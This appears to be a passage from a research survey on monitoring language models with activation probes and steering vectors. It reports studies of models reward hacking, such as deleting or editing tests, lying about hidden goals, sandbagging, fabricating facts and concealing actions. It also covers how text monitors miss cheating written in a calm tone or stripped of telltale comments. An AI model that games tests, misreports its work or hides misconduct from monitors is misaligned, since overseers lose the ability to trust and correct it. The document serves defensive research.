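The most useful result for monitoring is that Claude could cheat without sounding distressed. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but in some cases its written reasoning was composed and methodical, so a text monitor that checks for signs of distress would have missed the cheating.

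Emotion vectors describe temporary states more than lasting traits. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking Claude's own. A high "angry" reading while Claude writes a tyrant's speech would be normal.

### A stable character, a simulated persona or the tone of the text

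Researchers disagree about what these directions measure. They may measure a stable character that belongs to the model itself, in which case the readings should stay much the same whatever part the model plays. They may instead measure a simulated persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the readings should change with the character the model is portraying. A third possibility is that the directions only summarise the tone of the recent text, in which case any good reader of the transcript could recover the same information.

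Several findings fit the third explanation. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors are arranged by pleasantness and intensity, like human emotions, but they expect a simple model of word meanings would show a similar arrangement. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion vectors even in a model with 124 million parameters, so a model can have them without having a sophisticated character.

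Researchers can test this explanation by keeping the text the same and changing something else, such as the model's weights in studies of emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code can give a hostile answer to a neutral question that the original model answers without hostility. *Persona Vectors* and later studies linked this change to movement along persona directions, which the tone of the question can't explain.

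Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious and edited the model's stored activations, leaving the text and weights unchanged. They shifted the activations that attention retrieves from earlier tokens by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, and only at the model's own words. When they then asked the model who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. The model therefore relies partly on its own earlier activations to continue a persona. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and the edit may be larger than natural variation.

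A third approach is to compare the model's activations with those of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained one probe on Gemma-3-27B and another on a text encoder, both to predict which tasks Gemma would choose over others. They then ran both probes on conversations in which the assistant carried out either a harmful task or a harmless one on the same subject, with and without instructions to be evil. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

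| Probe reads | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only Gemma's own activations reversed the preference, which is good evidence that they contain more than a description of the task. However, the encoder's score also moved towards zero, and a similar encoder probe did reverse its ranking of true and false statements under instructions to lie. A better encoder might close more of the gap. The direction also affects Gemma's choices. When Gilg and colleagues added it to one task and subtracted it from the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. With the signs reversed, it fell to about 1%.

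The same experiment counts against a stable character, because the probe's scores reversed, which should not have happened if it measured preferences that Gemma itself holds behind every persona. The probe was trained only on the default assistant, whose preferences were slightly opposed to the evil persona's (r = −0.15), yet the probe's scores correlated positively with the evil persona's choices (r = 0.24). Different personas therefore seem to share some machinery for preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to all personas and found no clear sign of them.

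The simulated-persona explanation fits these results best, and it also explains why directions taken from fiction work on the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted their early vectors from descriptions of a man called Alex, and Sofroniew and colleagues used short stories, yet both sets of vectors change how an assistant behaves. The assistant is still a privileged persona. In Lu and colleagues' conversation with the inside-information broker, a run of practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range, and it then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport.

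A reading along a persona direction is therefore evidence about the character a model is portraying at that moment. To measure a tendency, researchers need readings from many unrelated conversations, preferably compared with readings from an earlier version of the model. They also need to take these readings from the model's replies, not the user's messages. When Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only during its own replies, the readings on the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that on those tokens the axis describes the user.

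*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests another possible explanation for emotion vectors: they are a proxy for the situation, such as having few options left or being watched, because people describe such situations in emotional language. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that desperation rose before cheating, but also that positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. The "paranoid" and "perfectionist" vectors also made destructive actions less likely, although only the first represents an emotion. Peiris argues that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. The emotion account could still hold if different emotions lead to different kinds of misconduct, as they do in people, but it would then be hard to refute.

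*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's emotion vectors change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This objection bears more on whether "emotion" is the right word than on whether the vectors predict behaviour.

Peiris proposes testing emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes found sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but reported no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stay flat while those features are active, a monitor that tracks desperation would miss deliberate concealment.

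## Readings of cheating, deception and fabrication

A probe trained on the misconduct itself might catch what an emotion vector misses. Researchers have trained such probes for three behaviours:

- Cheating, or reward hacking, is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task.
- Deception, as many of these studies define it, is stating something that the model represents as false.
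- Fabrication is making something up without knowing whether it is true.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent deletes the test that exposes the bug, reports that the bug is fixed, and recommends a manual page that doesn't exist. The deletion is cheating, the report is probably a lie, and the manual page is probably a fabrication. If the agent had instead said that it deleted the test, it would have cheated without lying.

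Each behaviour needs its own training labels. Labelling cheating requires comparing the agent's actions with what the programmer wanted. Labelling a fabrication requires checking whether the manual page exists, and labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believed, which a transcript may not show. If the labels recorded only whether each statement was true, the lie and the fabricated manual page would be in the same class, and a probe could not learn to distinguish them.

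### Cheating on programming tasks

A label for cheating can mark every attempt or only the successful ones. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B wrote programs for competition problems. The model could see some tests, and in one version of the task it could also edit them. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether the program worked. The prompts permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of runs. For most runs, GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers.

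The attempt label covers every run in which the agent takes a shortcut. The success label also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so an agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another is labelled harmless. When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on successes detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for monitors trained on attempts. Some success-trained monitors did worse than chance, presumably because most attempts were labelled harmless in their training data. The gap was much smaller when the tests were read-only.

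*Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating, since an honest attempt can contain a bug. It also leaves failed attempts to cheat out of its cheating rate because they earned no reward. That makes sense for measuring how often cheating earns reward, but an alarm should go off for failed attempts too.

Cheating is more common on some problems than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the problem. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared honest and cheating runs on the same problem. Their best activation probe, which averages the eight highest token scores, reached an AUROC of 0.987. Combining activation probes with features of the finished files raised this to 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. However, a classifier given only the files reached 0.985, so most of this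 cheating was visible in the code. Unlike that classifier, the activation probe can be read before the files are finished, when a warning might help to predict the agent's next step. With three quarters of the final turn written, its AUROC was 0.949.

The probes generalised unevenly. When Jiang and colleagues left some kinds of shortcut out of training, the probes scored 0.99 at detecting unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution file, but only 0.76 to 0.82 at detecting test tampering. Two probes that had been almost equally good scored 0.917 and 0.634 on a different set of programming problems, and the lower score came from the probe the team had selected as best.

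One way to get labels without judging individual answers is to train one copy of a model to cheat and another to behave normally. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its monitor on activations from two such copies and tested it on copies trained with a mixture of cheating and ordinary examples. However, the monitor may learn to recognise the altered model even when that model isn't cheating.

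Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three much larger open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). The researchers found a direction by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. To check that it represented a real concept, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an image-conversion program that hid information it would need later in a nearly imperceptible signal. Neither passage resembles the synthetic examples, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure.

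Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs on three common agent benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. Typical cases included copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two and still solve the task honestly, so the rates don't show how often the models tampered with tests or stole answers. They also aren't comparable with Qwen3-8B's 0.9%.

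Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in both results. When a probe flags a case and a text monitor doesn't, the probe may have found hidden cheating or made a mistake, and telling which requires an independent label.

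### A probe for the intention to deceive

Many deception probes follow a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025 as *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how the training works:

1. Take a true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
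2. Present it as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Ignore the end of the statement, so that the remaining words could still lead to a truth or a falsehood.
4. Train a logistic regression on the activations to predict which instruction came first.

The words are the same in both versions, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.3-70B in settings that included role play, an agent that hides an illegal share tip from its boss, and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 96% of lies in the role-play set. Cooney later found that the released code had set this threshold from individual token scores,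 although a reply's score is the average across its tokens. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%.

The probe also flagged completely honest replies, and later studies found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role play. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. The standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets, but scored only 0.374 on one where models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. Choosing the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because they chose the wordings after seeing the results.

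In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B were much better at detecting a context that called for deception than at telling a lie from an honest reply within one context. The best probes scored perfectly in the training format, and four of the five also scored above 0.95 on a set in which the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the preceding scenario differed. On the role-play set, where the scenario stayed the same and the replies differed, the best score was 0.706. The model's small size may partly explain this lower score, since the original probe reached 0.964 on the role-play set.

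A score below 0.5 is especially easy to misread. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels for both, so nobody can say which one it has learned to read. With a rival, the two are opposites, and for any fixed probe

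AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1

The trained model lied to the rival every time, but the true bit could still be read from its activations. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 for the true bit. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own might suggest that the model had erased or hidden the truth. The probe trained on both had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may have read a stored copy. The Apollo training pairs have a similar ambiguity, because the instruction to deceive and any intention to deceive always occur together.

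### Why "deceptive" is hard to label

Kretschmar and colleagues' *Liars' Bench*, from late 2025, collects lies from six scenarios. Models tell some of these lies because of a prompt and others because of training. According to Cooney, Apollo-style probes scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. But some of the labels are doubtful. In one part, the prompt makes answering a multiple-choice question correctly look dangerous, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model otherwise answers correctly. When Cooney had another model check the answers, it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers.

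Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that better answer keys would not be enough to evaluate a deception detector. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting just as reflexively. To tell reflex from strategy, researchers would have to vary what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

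Role play is ambiguous for a different reason. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about posture and eye contact. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Calling its answers lies assumes that it still believed it was Gemini.

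Labels can instead come from written reasoning in which a model states its intention to deceive. This is sound for current models, but the data then contains only deception that the model wrote down, so the tests can't show whether a probe would catch any other kind.

Cooney built a stricter test from thirteen models trained to hold a secret and deny it, keeping only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine forms in a French translation but denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies. A text monitor that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the lies had been selected using that reasoning. Researchers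 can confirm a lie only by detecting it in some other way, so the test leaves out lies that nobody can detect.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) label knowing falsehoods (statements that the model believes to be false) regardless of the model's intention. Most of their 163,016 training conversations contain the evidence for the label, such as a tool result that the model then misreports. Their probes read several layers and many tokens. In many tests, the researchers also append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

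The results on seven models of the same kind and one new one were much better than Cooney's. The probes had to separate lies about a hidden goal from honest denials of other goals. Their AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Larger and more varied training data seem to help a great deal. But the model's own relative probability of admitting or denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Reading the intermediate layers of these models therefore added little to reading their output probabilities.

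### Invented names and facts

Labels for fabrication are easier to get because they depend on facts outside the model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item and marked it as supported or not. Items it found too little information about also counted as fabricated, so an obscure but real person could get the wrong label. In a test with planted errors, this procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

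The probe gives every token a score, and the score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens:

score(item) = max_i sigmoid(w·h_i + b)

Here h_i is the activation at token i. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. A probe trained to score all of these tokens highly would learn to flag harmless words such as "born". Training therefore starts with a label for every token and gradually shifts to using the highest score in each item.

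The table gives results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Method | AUROC | Fabrications caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's earlier layers. They make fabrications easier to detect but can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that linear probes capture only shallow patterns.

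A flag from Obeso and colleagues' probe doesn't mean that the model had detected its own fabrication. Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. In those tests, the probes had access only to the activations of the model reading the text, so they couldn't have detected the writing model's uncertainty. They may be detecting that the reading model has little information to support a name, which would fit the definition of fabrication.

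The probe can miss errors that combine real names wrongly, such as crediting a real author with someone else's book, because no single item is invented. It is also too inaccurate to stop answers automatically. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping an answer at the first token the probe flagged improved accuracy, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

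### Does the model know it is cheating?

Goodfire's title claims that models know when they are reward hacking. The check against internet text supports only a weaker claim, that models represent the topic of cheating whenever it comes up. When a model reads about computer makers and speed tests, its activations lie far along the direction even though it isn't cheating. A monitor that uses this direction might also flag an agent that is honestly reviewing a colleague's tampered tests.

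Better evidence comes from keeping the topic the same while the conduct changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. The instructions were there from the start, but steps before the agent started acting on them counted as harmless, so a probe that detected only the topic of the secret task would have flagged those steps too. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the agent's activations could carry information about the secret instructions, which the text monitors did not see.

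In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, which a difference in topic can't explain. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found a similar difference within one model, whose deception scores were higher when it underperformed on purpose than when a password made it do its best. But training other models in habits such as using double negatives caused many false alarms, so wording can still mislead such probes.

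The reverse test keeps the conduct the same and changes the wording. Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency detector to penalise cheating during training, and the model learned to cheat in code with almost no comments. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts, so it wasn't relying on the words that had revealed the cheating.

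Steering experiments give less support to the idea that these directions control behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to Llama-3.1-8B, the model became more likely to judge a role-play transcript deceptive, but its own replies hardly became more deceptive.

A probe can reliably detect conduct without showing that the model knows it is doing wrong. Jiang and colleagues' prompt for editable tests told the model to get a pass by any means necessary, so the model had little reason to regard a shortcut as forbidden. Their probes detected shortcuts equally well with and without that permission, so they may only be detecting that the model is altering a test.

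A sharper experiment would have an agent delete the same test in two situations, once after the user called the test outdated and asked for its removal, and once without permission. A probe for test deletion should give both the same score, while a probe for cheating should score only the second highly. In a third situation, the agent could mistakenly believe that it has permission. If the cheating probe's score stayed low, the probe would be tracking what the agent believes about its own act, although calling this knowledge would also require evidence that the agent uses the belief.

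## Risk posture as attitude to risk, danger of the next action and likelihood of harm

Probes for cheating, deception and fabrication each cover one kind of misconduct, but an operator often wants to know how risky an agent is overall. People sometimes call this the agent's risk posture, a term with no fixed meaning. In NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), it means the level of risk that managers consider appropriate for a project. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, use it for how boldly a language model acts on the danger it perceives. For a model at work, the term can name three quantities:

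- Attitude to risk is how much danger or uncertainty the model accepts for a given gain.
- The danger of the next action is how bad the consequences could be if the model does what it is about to do.
- The likelihood of harm is the probability that the model will do something harmful in its present circumstances.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills is about to send $40,000 to a supplier. Nobody can reverse the payment, so the action is dangerous. The likelihood of harm depends mostly on whether the invoice is genuine, and the agent's attitude to risk shows in how much doubt it tolerates before paying.

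| Situation | Attitude to risk | Danger of next action | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has confirmed the bank details and is about to pay | Cautious | High | Low |
| The agent has made every check, but a forged document fooled it | Cautious | High | High |
| The agent skipped the checks, but the invoice is genuine | Bold | High | Low |
| The agent would skip the checks, but it can only read the account balance | Bold | Low | Low |

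A probe for the stakes of the conversation could give a high score in all four cases, because a large sum is always involved.

### Attitude to risk in choices between gambles

Sun and colleagues measured attitude from behaviour alone. They had six language models and 100 people navigate a drone, triage patients and invest money. Each participant first stated how risky the situation was, then chose an action on a scale from cautious to bold. For each participant and task, the researchers fitted a curve E(x), the expected boldness (from 1 to 5) at stated risk x, and defined attitude as its average height:

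A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Two models that state the same risk but act differently therefore get different values of A. Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Across all six models, the drone ranking correlated at only 0.33 with the ranking from each of the other tasks, which could easily be chance with so few models.

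To find attitude in a model's activations, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, first had to establish what Gemma-2-9B prefers. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Offer the model two gambles, each with its own probabilities of winning $0, $50 and $100.
2. Keep the gamble it chooses, replace the other with a random new one, and ask again without mentioning the earlier choice.
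3. Repeat this for 3,000 choices and estimate how strongly the model prefers each region of the space of gambles.
4. Ask the model to describe the appeal of each gamble in one word, and save its activations.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the preferences from the activations, and use its coefficients as the steering direction.

The third step works if the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)), where π measures how strongly the model favours each gamble. The share of time each gamble spends as the current choice then approaches a value proportional to π. For example, if the model picks one gamble over another two thirds of the time, the first has twice the π of the second and will be the current choice twice as often. The regression in the last step was a Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so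 sets many to zero.

Zhu and colleagues compared this direction with two others. They based one on the highest price the model said it would pay for each gamble. For the other, they subtracted the average activation for words such as "safety" and "shelter" from the average for words such as "risk" and "danger". They then steered the model while it made four choices that psychologists have long used to study people:

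| Risky option | Certain option | Average result of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | Win $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | Lose $3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | Lose $5 |

In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200 on average, so someone who takes the certain $3,000 gives up $200 on average to avoid the risk. One way to model this is to assume that the value of money grows more slowly than its amount. If x dollars are worth √x, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √4,000 = 50.6 and the certain option is worth √3,000 = 54.8, so the person takes the certain $3,000. The gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 50.6², or about $2,560. If x dollars are worth x^a instead, the two options are worth the same when a is about 0.78, and the certain $3,000 is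 worth more when a is lower.

People tend to take the certain $3,000 but to gamble when the same sums are losses, so one choice is weak evidence of their general attitude. Zhu and colleagues therefore averaged over all four. Gemma chose the risky option more often when they added either of the two directions derived from its answers about gambles, and less often when they subtracted it. The direction derived from risk-related words barely changed its choices.

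This is evidence that the directions affect choices, but they may not represent a taste for risk. Steering worked best at layers 39 and 41 of 42, just before the model produces its answer. The example prompt in the paper lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble always came first, a direction that only made the model favour "A" would look like one that made it seek risk. Zhu and colleagues also did not test random directions for comparison. Repeating the experiment on the smaller Gemma-2-2B could not show whether the directions represent a taste for risk, because that model always chose the risky option.

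The directions may also change how dangerous things seem to the model. Steering changed Gemma's ratings of 150 real-life risks, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. When steered towards risk, it described stealing an extra TV cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft". A model can make the same choice because it underestimates the danger or because it accepts too much of it. Distinguishing the two requires a separate measure of perceived risk, like the one Sun and colleagues used.

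### Talking about risk and taking it

The word lists may explain why that direction had so little effect. The risk list includes "accident", "hazard" and "loss", and the safety list includes "refuge", "guarantee" and "gain". The difference between their averages probably separates text about danger from text about safety. A cautious person may think about accidents more than a gambler does, so there is little reason to expect that making danger more prominent would make a model bolder.

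In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that describing risk and taking it involve different directions. They built directions in nine ways for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models played a card game and a balloon game, in which each further card or pump earns more but might bring a loss. The models also answered questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks. The table gives the median effect of steering, in units of how much the effects of random directions vary. Effects below 3.5 do not count as clearly different from random.

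| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 to 33.4 |

Directions from descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, while directions from the models' own choices made them take more risks without making them call themselves risk-takers. Directions from instructions seemed to do both, but one of the instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", which is a request for a large number as well as for risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these directions that matched quantities and other surface cues, only 32% of the effect on choices remained.

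Even the directions derived from the models' own choices did not capture a general attitude to risk, since they kept only 7% of their effect on the game that had not supplied the choices. Models could still show a consistent attitude across tasks, as most of those in the study by Sun and colleagues did, if separate computations for each task happened to produce it. But an operator could not then read that attitude from one direction, and a probe built from gambles may reveal little about how an agent that pays invoices treats risk.

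Questionnaires cannot replace measuring a model's actual risk-taking, because a model can report more caution while taking more risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined one direction that affects choices with one that affects self-description, and made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

Strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature is another way to change a model's attitude to risk. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) does this with a feature for risk aversion while a model chooses between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. It compares this with telling the model to be, say, 20% more risk-averse, and notes that such an instruction can also change how the model represents other economic concepts. Strengthening the feature is a cleaner intervention, but the researchers chose the feature partly by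 its label. As with the word lists, a feature with the right label may mostly respond to text about risk.

### The danger of the next tool call

For an agent that acts through tools, it may be more useful to read the danger of the next action. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took recorded agent runs from a dataset by the chip company NVIDIA and cut each run off just before a decision. They then averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, at six layers in GPT-OSS and four in Gemma, and converted the averages into sparse autoencoder features. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool. For steps that did, a second probe predicted how risky the tool call would be, using three tiers:

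| Tier | Number of tools | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 920 | Reads information and changes nothing | Searches, financial data |
| Medium | 27 | Creates or writes something of limited scope | Writing a file, generating an image |
| High | 21 | Logs in, sends messages or runs potentially dangerous commands | Sending email, deleting an account |

Keyword rules assigned each tool to a risk tier, so the labels don't reflect what the agent does with the tool. An email with a birthday greeting and one with the company's passwords both count as high-risk. The rules are also somewhat arbitrary, since they put a tool called "run-code" in the medium tier and one called "python_exec" in the high tier. None of the published examples of high-risk tools makes payments, so an operator would have to extend the list for an agent that pays bills.

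The next table compares these probes with probes on the raw activations and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The last measure, macro-F1, gives each tier equal weight.

| Measure | Model | Most common answer | Sparse features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Tool need, accuracy | Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
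| Risk tier, accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Risk tier, accuracy | Gemma 3 27B | 86.7% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Risk tier, macro-F1 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Risk tier, macro-F1 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

An accuracy of 90.3% is only slightly better than the 88.8% that a program would score by calling every action low-risk. Unlike that program, the sparse probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls by GPT-OSS, with 20 false "high" ratings. The raw probe caught 64 of 83, with 8 false "high" ratings, on a slightly different set of steps.

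Tatsat and Shater prefer sparse features despite their lower accuracy, because a reviewer can see which features caused an alarm. Gemma's most important features for risk had labels that would help a reviewer, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", but one of GPT-OSS's top five had the unhelpful label "motivation / overcoming challenges". A language model wrote these labels, so they are only guesses. An operator could use raw activations for the alarm and look up the sparse features only for flagged steps, but the features would then describe the situation without explaining the alarm.

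The password features also raise the possibility that the probe detects a subject more than an action. A test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, supports this suspicion. Without any retraining, the tool-need probe on sparse features agreed with the benchmark's answers on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. Agreement on the risk tier was only 47% and 44% with sparse features, and 52% and 53% with raw activations. Some of the disagreement may come from fitting the benchmark's tools into the three tiers. But in one trading episode, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps as high-risk:

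| Step | Tier by the rules | Probe's probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Place an order | High | 0.98 |
| Look up the order | Low | 0.67 |
| Cancel the order | Medium | 0.81 |
| Read the account information | Low | 0.84 |
| Open a support ticket | Medium | 0.98 |

If this is typical, the alarm on the bill-paying agent would already go off when the agent checked its balance. The probe would then be measuring something close to the stakes of the conversation.

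### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Tatsat and Shater also set some sparse features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again. Removing the ten most important features changed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 features changed it on only one of ten for Gemma. This ablation changes only the probe's input, and the model never runs on the altered features. It therefore identifies the features that the probe depends on, but can't show that the model uses them to decide whether to call a tool.

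In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model's decision to call a tool. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first verb in each pair and answered in text for the second. They computed a tool-call vector by averaging the differences between the paired activations at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt. Adding this vector during the "discuss" requests made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it during the "write" requests stopped every call.

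The same direction, rescaled, also worked every time on requests for web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, adding the original vector turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models, though the one in Granite-3.3-8B worked less reliably on new kinds of request.

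An operator could in principle subtract this vector to hold back a call that looks dangerous. But the vector controls whether the model calls a tool at all, and nobody has shown that it distinguishes a payment from a search. Nobody has yet tested whether a direction for risk tiers changes which tools an agent will use.

Probes on middle layers can also recognise kinds of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data, according to *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026). GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that required one, and a probe for tool need flagged about 75% of these failures. The probe flagged 74% of all steps that required a tool, so the need was about as detectable when the model did not act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports the same gap between what activations encode and what agents do. It uses a probe's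 prediction to choose the opening words of the agent's reply, which improved the balance between accuracy and the cost of tool calls.

### From an internal state to a harmful act

There is a similar gap between recognising danger and avoiding it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, all now old, on 328 situations in which an earlier agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. When asked about a short description of the action, every model recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases. When shown the full record of the run, the models recognised it in 78% of cases on average. When placed in the same situation just before the risky step, they acted safely only 13% of the time on average.

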